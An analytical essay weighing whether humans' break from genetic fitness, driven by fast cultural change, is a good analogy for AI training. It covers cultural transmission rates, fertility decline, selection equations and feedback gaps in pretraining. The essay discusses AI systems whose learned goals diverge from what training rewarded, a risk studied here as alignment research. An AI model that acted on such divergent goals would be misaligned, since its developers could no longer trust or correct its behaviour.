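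The interval before that is hard to explain with any theory based on transmission. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports no gap in the African Oldowan record large enough to suggest that hominins ever lost the knowledge of toolmaking. If they taught or copied toolmaking throughout, transmission went on for more than two million years with only slow improvement. But they might instead have repeatedly reinvented simple flakes, which a continuous record cannot rule out.

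The 600,000 years since then span 30,000 generations of 20 years each, and farming began in roughly the last 500 of them. If culture had been running 100,000 times faster than biological evolution from the start, it is hard to see why people took so long to plant crops. Something must have sped culture up along the way.

The brain was also changing, so it is one possible cause. Key describes growth and structural change in hominin brains during the second half of the Middle Pleistocene, the period from about 750,000 to 125,000 years ago. He thinks biology and culture drove each other, with better tools bringing better food, which could support a larger brain, which could manage more complicated tools and hunts.

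Separating cause from effect in such a loop is very difficult. For example, by 1.42 million years ago a hominin in Africa had a small bony projection at the base of the middle finger's hand bone, which steadies the hand under heavy loads. Key leaves open whether this projection made hand-axes practical, or whether hominins had already used hand-axes for several hundred thousand years and selection favoured the hands that coped best.

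Pope's argument allows for a gradually changing brain. But if the brain and culture were both improving and each depended on the other, culture alone did not cause the rise in human capability.

### Group size and sudden jumps

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that the size of a population affects how much culture it can keep. A large group has more people who might think of something new and more experts to learn from. It is also less likely to lose a skill by accident. Suppose each expert independently has a 50% chance of dying without a successor. A village with five experts has about a 3% chance of losing the skill in one generation, but with 20 experts the chance is about one in a million.

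Henrich's best-known case is Tasmania, whose people lost some of their complex tools. He attributed the loss to demographic changes that left them with too few people to learn from. Tasmanians presumably had the same kind of brain as people elsewhere. If he is right, the same kind of brain can sustain very different amounts of technology, which would strongly support Pope's view.

Laboratory experiments support the same conclusion. Volunteers make something, such as a paper aeroplane or a basket, and later volunteers try to improve on it. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, improvements are more likely to accumulate when people can teach or talk, and when groups are larger or only partly connected to one another.

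An afternoon of making paper aeroplanes is weak evidence about prehistory, though. Tasmania was isolated as well as small, so it is hard to tell which factor mattered. There are also doubts about what population size is supposed to explain. *Complexity and technological evolution* argues that some of the standard evidence doesn't show technology becoming more complex. One often-cited study counted outstanding contributions to academic fields and found more of them over time. Another showed that inventions such as the transistor and the electric motor grew out of earlier inventions. Both findings could hold even if new devices were no more complex than the ones they replaced.

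Culture might also have sped up its own growth. *Game-Changing Innovations* presents a mathematical model in which some inventions alter the conditions under which culture evolves. A better way of storing food, for instance, could support a larger population, which could keep more skills and invent more. The model can produce long periods of little change followed by abrupt jumps, all without biological change, so a jump in the archaeological record doesn't prove that a new kind of brain evolved. The change may also have been gradual, since gradual change can look sudden when few sites survive.

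*Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* examines how learning what earlier generations knew takes more time and effort as knowledge accumulates. If each generation has to spend longer catching up, it has less time to add anything, and cultural accumulation slows unless people find more efficient ways to learn.

### Measured rates of change

Archaeologists have measured the speed of cultural change, though in the dimensions of objects and not in amounts of knowledge. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, collected 573 rates of change in human technologies, such as the length of stone points, the thickness of pots and the size of houses. He compared them with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies. His unit is the darwin:

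rate = |ln x₂ − ln x₁| / Δt

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes at the start and end, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. If spear points lengthen from 50 to 55 millimetres over a century, the rate is about 950 darwins.

The technologies averaged 4,709 darwins and the animals 3,187, but comparing these averages can mislead. Change looks faster over short periods because ups and downs partly cancel out over long ones. Perreault therefore fitted a statistical model that compares technologies and animals over equal periods.

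| Comparison | Speed of culture relative to biology |
|---|---|
| Perreault, over one month | About equal |
| Perreault, over one year | 1.5 times |
| Perreault, over 1,000 years | 5.7 times |
| Perreault, per generation | Roughly 40 times |
| Pope's estimate | About 100,000 times |

Over 1,000 years, a typical dimension of a technology changes by about 42% and a typical dimension of an animal by about 6%. The gap is larger per generation because Perreault counts a human generation as 20 years, while some of the animals live for only months. The per-generation estimate is rough and follows from his fitted coefficients.

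Pope's estimate is about information, so these results do not refute it. A pot's walls can thicken without anyone learning anything, and a potter can invent a glaze without changing the thickness. Perreault also suspects that the record hides the fastest cultural changes, because archaeologists can mistake them for one people replacing another. He is unsure whether his findings extend to social norms, institutions or modern computing.

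Even so, ordinary crafts changed far more slowly than one would expect from Pope's figure. Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years. Conformity and the drawbacks of breaking with custom hold people back, and an estimate based on how often neurons update doesn't account for either. Culture does seem to change faster than biology, as Pope's argument requires, but only some cultures, at some times, seem to have changed enormously fast.

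### Kulveit's objection

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, rejects Pope's claim that death wipes out what other animals learn. Young animals imitate their parents. Mothers influence their offspring through hormones and conditions in the womb, many animals inherit useful microbes, and beavers inherit dams. He also points to mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same. They make up about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex, and he thinks they would be very well suited to imitation.

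Kulveit argues that if passing on more learning would have brought enormous benefits, selection could have produced it long before humans appeared. He therefore doubts that there was a huge unused resource of the kind Pope describes. He thinks animals probably passed on about as much learning as was worthwhile, until something else made it worthwhile to pass on more.

A commenter replied that these channels are far weaker than speech. Epigenetic changes only adjust how much of a protein the body makes. A beaver's dam shapes its offspring's surroundings but does not last for many generations. Mirror neurons might help a monkey learn how to do something, but not why it works, which matters more for future inventions. The commenter suggested amending Pope's premise slightly to say that other animals may keep some of what they learn but do not go on improving it. Morgan made a compatible point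 to SciTechDaily, saying that epigenetic inheritance and parental effects do accumulate but run into constraints and stop accumulating.

The repair saves the premise but somewhat weakens the explanation. Pope wanted the loss of learning at death to explain why other animals never had a similar rise in capability. If they retain some of that learning across generations and still fail to improve on it, that failure needs a further explanation.

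Kulveit's preferred explanation is that culture was a new search process, a second kind of evolution that ran on brains instead of genes. An idea spreads when each person who holds it passes it on to more than one other person on average. After 50 rounds, the number of people who hold the idea falls to about 0.5% of the starting number if the average is 0.9, but grows more than 100-fold if it is 1.1. A small change in the average can therefore determine whether ideas die out or multiply. Once ideas were multiplying, many brains could search at the same time, and discoveries outlived the people who made them. Kulveit suggests that this search found fire, symbolic language and the division of labour.

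Kulveit illustrates the difference from Pope's account with a fantasy world in which any human ancestor who repeats one exact string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises their fitness by 50%. The ancestors can already remember 128 bits and lack only the right string, so better memory or clearer speech would not help. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible strings, so they could search for ages without any benefit and then gain all of it at once. Kulveit thinks such a world is much more prone to sudden jumps, and that if culture began this way, the human case gives more reason to expect jumps in AI.

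The chimpanzees in Zambia fit this story well. They could copy the use of the box, but for three months they had no solution to copy. However, people designed the box to be hard to solve, so it is weak evidence about which inventions were available to early hominins. Nobody has identified a real counterpart to the 128-bit string, and Kulveit does not claim to know what happened. He uses the example to show that Pope cannot rule out such a cause.

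Kulveit also warns against using modern people as evidence of what humans were like before culture accumulated. He estimates that genes have had about 10,000 generations to adapt to a world shaped by culture, so children's talent for learning from others may be a result of culture rather than its cause. Likewise, the loyalty of Chihuahuas is a product of domestication and doesn't show that their wolf ancestors had a large unused capacity for it. The possibility that culture shaped children's learning abilities weakens the experiments of Herrmann and Dean as evidence about origins, whichever side cites them.

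Pope's conclusion depends on knowing what caused the human rise in capability. Kulveit says no one understands the cause well enough, and the archaeological record supports him on this.

### Byrnes's three ingredients

Byrnes accepts that people transmit ideas far better than other animals do. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* he argues that this is only one of three ingredients of progress:

1. People generate ideas and pass them on.
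2. They select the ideas that are true or useful.
3. They keep building new ideas on the ones that survive, with no fixed limit.

He thinks Pope discusses the first at length and leaves out the other two. A village that copied every remedy perfectly, including the useless ones, would accumulate a longer list each generation, but its people would not get any healthier. A well-run scientific community removes mistakes from its textbooks, so the next generation starts with textbooks that are better as well as longer.

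Chimpanzees can select better methods, but they seem to be weak at it. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, researchers taught chimpanzees a laborious way to get a token out of a puzzle box, then let them watch a high-ranking female use a quicker one. Only a small minority switched while the old method still worked. When the researchers made the old method much less efficient, most of the chimpanzees that saw a better one adopted it. Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, ran a similar test with 167 American children aged three to five, most of whom switched to the better method when they saw it.

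Byrnes distinguishes two ways to select ideas. One is to test them against the world, as natural selection does with organisms. The other is discernment, the sense that an idea is plausible and fits with everything else one knows. He imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, although they received no new data and had no machine to check their proofs. Byrnes calls such open-ended improvement autonomous learning. Discernment also improves with practice, so people who have thought about mathematics for years can tell much more reliably which ideas are worth pursuing.

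Early culture may not have needed much discernment. The *Open Encyclopedia* describes payoff-biased learning, in which people copy whoever seems most successful. A young hunter can copy the best hunter's bow, arrows and lucky hat without knowing which of them matter. In experiments, technology has improved this way even when nobody correctly understood why it worked. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* raises the possibility that accumulation follows from social transmission itself, without any special mental ability. Byrnes's case for discernment is therefore much stronger for mathematics and science than for hand-axes.

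His third ingredient closely resembles Morgan and Feldman's open-endedness, and researchers have not settled where it came from. Larger populations, richer languages and eventually writing might have produced it in brains that had long been capable of it, which would fit Pope's view. Or it might have required a new mental ability, such as recognizing that a feature that makes a hammer work would also improve an axe. In that case, culture greatly multiplied the effects of a change in the brain, and Yudkowsky would be right about what started the human rise.

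## Did culture outrun selection and break the tie to fitness?

Whatever started the rise in human capability does not explain why people stopped using it to have more descendants. The human population grew from a few million when farming began to more than eight billion today. But over the last two centuries, in one country after another, people who could afford larger families than their grandparents began to have smaller ones. Soares and Pope both see this as a break with genetic fitness but disagree about its cause. Some critics doubt that there was a break.

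### Whether there was a break

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares separates two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that humans do not literally pursue inclusive fitness and regularly give up some of it for other things. The second, which he admits is more controversial, is that the future would not be very good if an AI cared about goodness only the way humans care about fitness.

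Soares supports the first claim with an imaginary bargain. Someone offers to kill you now and use your atoms to build a machine that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. A creature that wanted only fitness could hardly get a better offer, but most people would be horrified. He concedes that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase a person's fitness, because selection would probably have found it already.

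Biologists had mostly settled this point long before. A commenter on the essay credits Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who in the late 1980s rejected the idea that animals and people try to maximise fitness. They argued that minds contain many separate adaptations that respond to things that usually went along with fitness, such as food, mates and kin. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). Taste buds suited a world of apples, roast rabbit and occasional near-starvation, and they work the same way in a world of cheap chocolate.

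If people never aimed at fitness, culture cannot have made them stop. But it could have changed how reliably their aims led to descendants, so finding out what motivates people cannot settle the dispute.

Some writers on AI judge selection by population size instead and conclude that it succeeded, since there are more than eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. They also argue that falling short of the maximum isn't failure, just as a billionaire who doesn't own everything is still good at getting rich. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) adds that a stronger drive to reproduce might have left fewer people alive today, because people with other interests built the industrial civilisation that led to the population explosion.

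Population size can mislead because selection responds to relative fitness. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala gives the example of some bushes that evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. The neighbours die, the new trees spread, and eventually the trees shade one another. Each now spends so much energy on its trunk that it bears less fruit than the old bushes did. Selection has favoured the genes for trunks, yet average reproduction has fallen. Conversely, the human population can boom while many people leave far fewer descendants than they could.

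Katja Grace proposes a broader standard in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2023). She argues that selection, in its widest sense, favours whatever tends to exist, including ideas, tools and even rocks at the bottoms of mountains. She thinks humans have a decent chance of spreading to other galaxies and so existing for an extremely long time, which she finds surprising in a species guided by urges that worked well 200,000 years ago.

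One commenter replied that this was group selection under another name. Selection will favour individuals who are driving their own group to extinction if they outdo the rest of the group in the meantime. Another commenter thought the argument had no right answer. If people one day replaced their DNA with another carrier of heredity, they would fail by the standard of spreading DNA but succeed by the standard of spreading whatever carries heredity. The history of life fits both standards equally well, because until now everything that reproduced had genes made of DNA or something very similar.

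Grace's standard is interesting, but it changes the question. The analogy with AI is about whether a learner keeps doing what its outer loop favoured. If the outer loop favours anything durable, almost any successful learner would pass, including a disastrous one.

### Fitness as a measurement

Sotala raises a more serious objection, arguing that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not a goal of selection. He imagines breeding 100 moths to be lighter in colour. The light version of the colour gene starts at 60% of the copies, and the dark version makes up the rest. The breeder lets all the lightest moths reproduce, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half the darkest. If every chosen moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the light version goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark version from 80 to 2,600. Their fitnesses are therefore 45 and 32.5, and the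 light version's share rises to 67.5%.

The breeder wanted light moths rather than fit ones, and the numbers measure how strongly. Sotala thinks natural selection works the same way, except that the favoured trait keeps changing. English peppered moths became darker when factories blackened the cities and lighter when the air cleared. So he thinks it makes more sense to ask whether humans still want the particular things selection favoured, such as children, sex and companionship, and mostly they do.

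He also denies that contraception created a new kind of choice. Foragers have long limited their families by killing or abandoning infants. Among the Ache of Paraguay, parents killed or abandoned about one child in five. During one period of fieldwork among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Farmers have larger families because they can put children to work, while foragers have to carry them through the forest. Sotala draws on Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning people to the habits of foragers. On this account, people have always weighed having children against other things, and their choices change with their circumstances.

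A commenter accepted nearly all of this but still thought the analogy worked. The commenter took the claim to be that the old drives once led to surviving children and now lead to fewer of them, not that a new drive appeared from nowhere. Sotala replied that he accepts a weak version of the argument, in which behaviour may drift when circumstances change, but rejects a strong version, in which the human record shows that behaviour will end up almost unrecognisable.

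The infanticide evidence supports Sotala's argument less than it seems to. A mother who can carry only one small child may raise more children to adulthood by spacing them out, so killing a newborn can increase her fitness. Modern parents in rich countries, by contrast, can expect nearly every child to survive. Whether their small families are a break from fitness depends on whether having fewer children leaves them with more descendants later, for instance more grandchildren.

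### Small families and later descendants

A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself without immigration. South Korean women had about six children each in 1960, about two by 1983 and 0.72 in 2023. These figures use the usual measure, which adds up the birth rates of women of every age in a single year. More than half the world's countries are now below replacement.

Having fewer offspring can increase fitness. A bird may raise more chicks by laying fewer eggs, because it may be unable to feed a large brood. Some evolutionary accounts explain small human families similarly: parents invest heavily in one or two children, who become rich enough to have many descendants.

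Goodman, Koupil and Lawson tested this idea in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness in a modern post-industrial society* (2012). They followed the descendants of 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. People who had fewer children did have more successful descendants across four generations, and the benefit was largest for families already well off. But the smaller families did not catch up in numbers, and the number of children someone had strongly predicted how many descendants they had later.

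This is good evidence of a real departure from fitness, at least in Sweden, though it doesn't rule out a delayed benefit. If a famine spared only the rich, having a small, wealthy family might improve fitness, and data from four generations of Swedes in a growing welfare state wouldn't show that. But parents can hardly be keeping their families small because they expect a disaster that still hasn't happened by their great-grandchildren's time.

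Whether humans are "misaligned" with fitness depends on the standard. Fitness has never been their main goal, they have been extraordinarily successful as a species, and many now leave fewer descendants than they easily could. Only the last is a change away from fitness, which is what Soares's analogy needs.

### How a norm can spread by having fewer children

If people learned how many children to have only from their parents, a preference for small families would soon become rare, because those who held it would have fewer children to teach. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson pointed out that people also learn from teachers, leaders and peers. A habit that leads someone to have fewer children may still spread if it helps them reach a position where others learn from them.

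A stripped-down version of their reasoning shows when this happens. Suppose that people who prefer small families have a fraction c fewer children than others but are b more likely, as a proportion, to become teachers. If a share m of what the young learn about family size comes from teachers and the rest comes from parents, then while the preference is rare it grows each generation by a factor of

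(1 − m)(1 − c) + m(1 + b)

Suppose people with the preference have 30% fewer children and are twice as likely to become teachers, so c is 0.3 and b is 1. With no influence from teachers, the preference becomes 30% less common each generation. If teachers provide half of the influence, it becomes 35% more common each generation and about 20 times as common after ten. It holds steady when teachers provide about 23% of the influence. The preference can spread without anyone campaigning for smaller families. It is enough that long training delays parenthood and that the people who complete it go on to run schools, newspapers and offices.

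Heidi Colleran and colleagues found a similar pattern in 22 high-fertility Polish communities (*Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline*, 2014). Women with little education had fewer children than expected if their neighbours were well educated. These women also had better-educated friends and acquaintances, which fits the idea that they were picking up their neighbours' norms. The average education in a community had a larger effect on the decline than a woman's own education.

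Still, a spreading norm is hard to separate from a spreading set of incentives. Well-educated neighbours may live where jobs for women pay better and children cost more. Colleran (2016), reviewing the field in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, notes that cultural models often make the same predictions as rival explanations. She recommends separately studying how low fertility starts, how it spreads and what maintains it, since each may have a different cause. Boyd and Richerson's mechanism is most convincing as an explanation of how low fertility spreads.

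Which explanation is right matters less for the comparison with AI, because schools, salaried work, pensions and contraceptives are all products of culture. On either account, people's own learning changed the conditions under which they decide to have children. The remaining question is how quickly selection could respond.

### How fast selection pushes back

Animal breeders predict the effect of selection with a short formula, the breeder's equation:

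R = h² × S

R is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. S, the selection differential, is the difference between the parents' average and the whole population's, counting each parent once per child. Heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation between people that comes from genes whose effects add up and pass reliably to children.

When the trait is family size itself, S equals the variance in family size divided by the mean. In a group of ten women, for example, three might have no children, one have one, four have two, one have three and one have four. That is 16 children, an average of 1.6 per woman. Averaged over the children instead, family size is 42/16, or about 2.6, because larger families contain more of the children and childless women contribute none. The difference between the two averages is S, which is about 1 here and would be exactly 1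 if the variance were also 1.6.

If the heritability is 0.1, selection adds

0.1 × (1.6 / 1.6) = 0.1 child per generation

Fertility would take five generations to rise from 1.6 to 2.1 children, or 150 years at 30 years per generation. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because it assumes that the variance ratio, heritability and norms stay constant.

The heritability is at least a reasonable guess. In *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* (2015), Tropf and colleagues used DNA from 6,758 British and Dutch women and attributed about 10% of the variation in their number of children to common genetic variants. The standard error was 5 percentage points, so the real figure could easily be half or twice that.

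| Assumptions | Net change per generation | Time to reach 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Heritability 0.1, fixed norms | +0.1 child | 150 years |
| Heritability 0.05, fixed norms | +0.05 child | 300 years |
| Heritability 0.2, fixed norms | +0.2 child | 75 years |
| Heritability 0.1, norms lower family size by 0.05 child per generation | +0.05 child | 300 years |
| Heritability 0.1, norms lower family size by 0.1 child per generation | None | Never |

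South Korea's fertility fell from six children per woman to two in 23 years. At 0.1 child per generation, selection would have added less than a tenth of a child in that time, so culture lowered fertility about 50 times as fast as selection would have raised it. That ratio is far smaller than Pope's 100,000, but it was easily enough to overwhelm selection.

Geneticists have also measured selection in modern populations, mostly by looking at traits that go along with having more or fewer children. Jonathan Beauchamp's *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States* (2016) studied Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. People with more of the genetic variants associated with long education had slightly fewer children. Beauchamp estimated that selection was reducing education by about a month and a half per generation, which is tiny compared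 with the years of schooling Americans had gained over the century.

Kong and colleagues found the same direction of selection in Iceland in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (2017). They combined many variants into one score and compared almost 130,000 people born between 1910 and 1990. The average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. At that rate, it would take a thousand years to fall by one standard deviation. The score captures only part of the genetic influence on education, and they thought the full genetic influence might be falling two or three times as fast.

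The illustration assumes considerably faster selection than Kong's estimates suggest. A heritability of 0.1 means that the genetic part of family size has a standard deviation of 0.4 children, so a gain of 0.1 child per generation is a quarter of a standard deviation. Kong's estimates are between 0.03 and 0.09 standard deviations per generation. Some difference is expected because selection acts on family size directly, but on education only through its connection with family size. Still, the estimate of 150 years for the recovery is probably more optimistic than cautious.

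Models of future fertility differ mainly in whether they assume that norms will stay the same. In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2019), Jason Collins and Lionel Page added inheritance to the United Nations' population forecasts. In their model, children from large families make up a growing share of each generation and partly inherit their parents' tendency to have large families, so fertility rises again and the world's population grows larger than the UN expected. Since 2019, fertility in many rich countries has kept falling.

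*Correlations in fertility across generations* (2014), by Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist, suggests how that is possible. In their model, people acquire ways of life from their parents and from others, and some of these lead to fewer children. Fertility recovers if no new ways of life appear, because those that lead to large families gradually take over. But it can stay low indefinitely if new ones keep appearing quickly enough, because selection keeps adjusting to ways of life that people are already abandoning. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* is therefore right that the decline may not last. But if fertility recovers only after culture slows down, that does not show that selection can control culture at its present speed.

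### Where selection caught up

Selection has sometimes kept pace with culture, or at least followed it. Most mammals stop making lactase, the enzyme that digests the sugar in milk, after weaning. Many people whose ancestors kept dairy animals keep making it all their lives, a trait called lactase persistence.

In *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022), Evershed and colleagues examined about 7,000 traces of fat on ancient pottery. Europeans had used milk widely since the first farmers arrived, thousands of years before most of them could digest it well as adults. Differences in milk use across times and places did little to explain how the gene for digesting milk in adulthood spread. The researchers suggest that for people without the gene, drinking milk was usually uncomfortable at worst, but became dangerous during famines or disease outbreaks, when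 diarrhoea could kill.

Even strong selection takes a long time to make a rare genetic variant common. If carriers leave 5% more descendants than other people, the variant takes about 90 generations, or around 2,700 years, to go from 1% of the population's copies of the gene to half. Lactase persistence could spread because people kept milking cows throughout that time, but the family norms of 2026 are unlikely to last that long.

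Farming also seems to have altered selection in West Africa. Frank Livingstone argued in *Anthropological Implications of Sickle Cell Gene Distribution in West Africa* (1958) that farmers who cleared forests created more sunlit pools where malarial mosquitoes could breed. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, so the gene became common even though two copies cause a serious illness.

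In both cases, selection adapted people's bodies to a cultural change, and people kept their cows and their fields. To reverse low fertility, selection would have to change what people want or whom they imitate. Those traits involve many genes of small effect, whereas lactase persistence depends on a single stretch of DNA. These cases show that selection can adapt people to a practice that lasts thousands of years, but they give little reason to expect it to quickly correct a norm that changes every few decades.

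### Speed or a missing goal

A simpler explanation for the break is that people never wanted fitness. New ways to get what they did want would then have eventually led them away from it, however slowly those ways arrived.

Pope himself gives a version of this in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). Selection can shape how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, but it cannot write values into the brain directly. A person needs the concept of inclusive fitness to want it, and no ancestral human had that concept, so selection could not favour reward circuits that made people want it. Pope compares instilling that desire through selection to steering a plane to a particular airport when you can only adjust the shape of its body at takeoff and don't know where the airport is.

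*The Evolution Argument Sucks* goes further and calls the task plainly impossible. A genome would have to make sure that every adult, whatever their upbringing, had the same highly abstract goal. If no genome could do this, selection's failure to produce one tells us little about how hard it is to give a system goals by other means.

But people didn't need a concept of genetic fitness for selection to give them desires that tracked it. A woman 50,000 years ago knew nothing about genes, but she could count her grandchildren. A desire for grandchildren that outweighed comfort and status would have tracked fitness more reliably than the mixture of desires people actually have. Perhaps such a desire would have had harmful side effects, such as making people neglect the alliances that kept their existing children alive. Or perhaps it made so little difference before contraception that selection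 never strongly favoured it. Either way, the lack of a concept of fitness is a better explanation for why people don't think about gene frequencies than for why they want so few grandchildren.

People did have some explicit goals about having descendants. The Book of Genesis contains the command to be fruitful and multiply, and noble families planned marriages around heirs for centuries. But these goals tended to weaken when circumstances changed. European birth rates fell even among people who heard the same verse in the same churches as their grandparents.

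Animals provide a partial test, because they can be drawn away from fitness without culture. *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), by Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz, describes male Australian jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, which were brown and shiny and had bumps like those on a female's back. The males had no concept of fitness, and no fast inner loop of theirs had invented the bottles. A rough rule for recognising females, combined with a new object, was enough to mislead them. So an animal that lacks fitness as a goal can be led astray even when it has hardly changed anything itself.

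Speed still matters in the beetle's case, because people filled the roadsides with bottles much faster than selection could make the males more discriminating. If the bottles had slowly come to resemble females over a million years, selection would probably have refined the males' rule for recognizing females along the way.

Two hypothetical cases help tell the explanations apart. If culture had changed just as fast but people had wanted descendants above everything else, they would have used modern medicine and farming to raise enormous families, and perhaps contraception to time the births well, so there would have been no break. The second case keeps people's actual desires but has culture change very slowly, with norms lowering family size by one-hundredth of a child per generation. In the illustration above, selection adds ten times that much each generation, so it would have cancelled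 nearly all of the change.

A missing goal therefore makes a break possible, and the speed of culture largely determines how big the break becomes and how long it lasts. A single invention can cause a sudden break even in a slow-moving culture, as the contraceptive pill might have done, but selection would then have had time to catch up before the next one. Pope's account of the human case needs both the missing goal and the speed. His fifth premise mentions rewards that do not track fitness, and his estimate of cultural speed explains why selection did not correct the results.

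In Yudkowsky's chronology, the break from fitness came late and in a burst. Culture changed quickly compared with selection during that burst, but people also gained cheap, reliable ways to have sex without having children. The human record contains no case of reliable contraception combined with slow technological change, so history alone can't show how much speed and contraception each contributed. The breeder's equation is better evidence for the role of speed because it gives a rate that culture had to exceed to outrun selection.

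### Separate training runs

Another reason Pope thinks the human break reveals little about AI is that he sees each person as a separate training run. He defends this view in *My objections* by comparing human and artificial learners on three levels.

| Level | In humans | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between brain cells | Weights |
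| Applies it to the present situation | Brain activity | Activations |

Selection changes genomes, and each child then has to learn from experience, so a hunter-gatherer's learned values were never copied into an office worker's brain. Training an AI directly changes what the model has learned, including any values.

The distinction affects how alarming the human case is. Two systems that learn from different data usually differ more than one system's behaviour does between two kinds of situation. Anyone who mistakes the first kind of difference for the second will expect an AI to change far more after training than the evidence warrants. Pope applies this to ice cream, an example Yudkowsky often uses. When a child eats ice cream, it activates reward circuits that selection built around other foods, and the child wants more. Pope concludes only that rewarding a behaviour makes it more common,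 so developers should avoid rewarding bad behaviour. He admits that this isn't easy, because modern systems often learn from reward functions whose details their creators don't know.

Mowshowitz accepts that this would explain the difference between ancestral and modern humans, but he is not reassured, because AI developers also keep training new, more capable systems with new data and techniques.

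In a comment under Mowshowitz's post, Pope uses a hypothesis to show how the same fact can have different implications for AI and for humans. The hypothesis is that learners trained by reward simply do what their training rewards, "without any weirdness". He thinks this is false, but closer to the truth than most people in the debate believe. If it were true, it would be fairly good news for AI, since developers choose the rewards. For humans, it would predict a large difference between ancient and modern behaviour, because each generation learns from different experiences and selection does not supervise any of that learning.

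Fertility data partly support Pope. Demographers have repeatedly found that the children of immigrants from high-fertility countries have families closer in size to those of the people they grow up among than their parents did. These children share most of their parents' genes and traditions but have different experiences, so this is what one would expect if each person learns afresh.

But much of the decline was too fast to fit a strict division between one generation's training and the next. In South Korea, women who had grown up in large families and were already adults in 1960 began to have fewer children than their mothers. They had largely formed their values in childhood, and were now responding to new clinics, new jobs and new advice. Pope can answer that people never stop learning, so their training was still going on. But then the human case does include learners who acquired their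 desires in one world and acted on them in another, which is the kind of change that Soares is worried about.

Separate runs can also influence one another. Wolfgang Lutz, Vegard Skirbekk and Maria Rita Testa suggested in *The Low-Fertility Trap Hypothesis* (2006) that people who grow up seeing few children come to want fewer themselves. The evidence is mixed, but the mechanism is plausible. Each generation's small families would become part of what the next generation learns from, so a change in behaviour could build up over generations even though every child starts with an untrained brain. Selection would meanwhile raise fertility by perhaps a tenth of a child.

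## Does model training have the same gap?

Natural selection could respond to small families only slowly, through the genes of later generations. Pope's sixth premise is that AI developers do not train models by any process like this. He wrote in April 2023, when pretraining was most of the work of making a language model. Developers have since added large amounts of reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, and his premise fits pretraining better than this newer training.

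### Pretraining

In pretraining, the loss averages the model's error over every position in a passage. For a passage of T tokens, it is

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Each term measures how well the model predicts one token from the tokens before it, so a 4,000-token passage provides about 4,000 measurements. The next weight update uses all of them.

Some inner-loop learning happens here. A model that reads a story about a woman called Odile soon becomes more likely to predict her name again, without any change to its weights. But the loss scores that prediction at the very next token. The model's guesses also never become part of the text it predicts from. If it predicts that Odile will take the train to Paris, but the next word in the story is "Lyon", its next prediction continues from "Lyon", so one odd guess cannot lead to a long stretch of odd behaviour. Behaviour can therefore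 change very little before it is corrected, so the feedback gap is tiny.

Gradient descent also corrects the weights that produced the prediction, whereas natural selection does not change the brain that made a choice.

None of this guarantees that a pretrained model has the goals its developers want. A small gap rules out only the problem that arose with human culture, which changed faster than natural selection could correct it. Soares worries that two systems can behave identically in training and differently afterwards, and that worry applies even if correction is immediate.

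Training does throw some learning away, because developers usually start a new leading model from random weights. Pope accepts this but points out that each new leading model uses several times as much computation as the last. If every model uses g times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used

1/g + 1/g² + 1/g³ + … = 1/(g − 1)

of the new model's computation. That is 11% if g is 10 and 50% if g is 3. Reusing all the old work perfectly would be worth having, but it would be nothing like the change from losing nearly everything at death to keeping some of it.

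The developers' search for a good design might also be a nested loop, because each trial model learns for a while before they discard it. Pope quotes OpenAI's statement in its GPT-4 report that extensive tuning is not feasible for very large training runs. OpenAI instead predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. If each trial model used a thousandth of the final run's computation, it would take a thousand of them to match that run. Pope doubts that all of OpenAI's tuning used that much computation.

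A commenter on Pope's essay suggested treating the developers as natural selection and an entire training run as one lifetime. By that comparison, a run over 15 trillion tokens in batches of 15 million would make a million updates between one design and the next, which sounds much more like the human case. But the developers choose the loss that guides those updates, and they can stop the run to inspect the model. Pope replied to a similar suggestion that he did not expect any developer suddenly to have 100,000 to a billion times as much computing power as all previous ones. His critic thought a better algorithm could produce a jump without extra computing power. Pope agreed that this was more likely, but it would not be the mechanism behind the human jump.

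### Nested training on purpose

Researchers have deliberately built two-level training, and Pope uses their results to argue that it is not worth the effort. His main example is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017. It prepares a network to learn new tasks from very few examples, such as sorting pictures into five categories after seeing one picture of each.

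The inner loop starts from shared weights θ and takes a few steps of gradient descent on the examples for one task. With a single step, this gives

θ′ = θ − α · ∂L(θ)/∂θ

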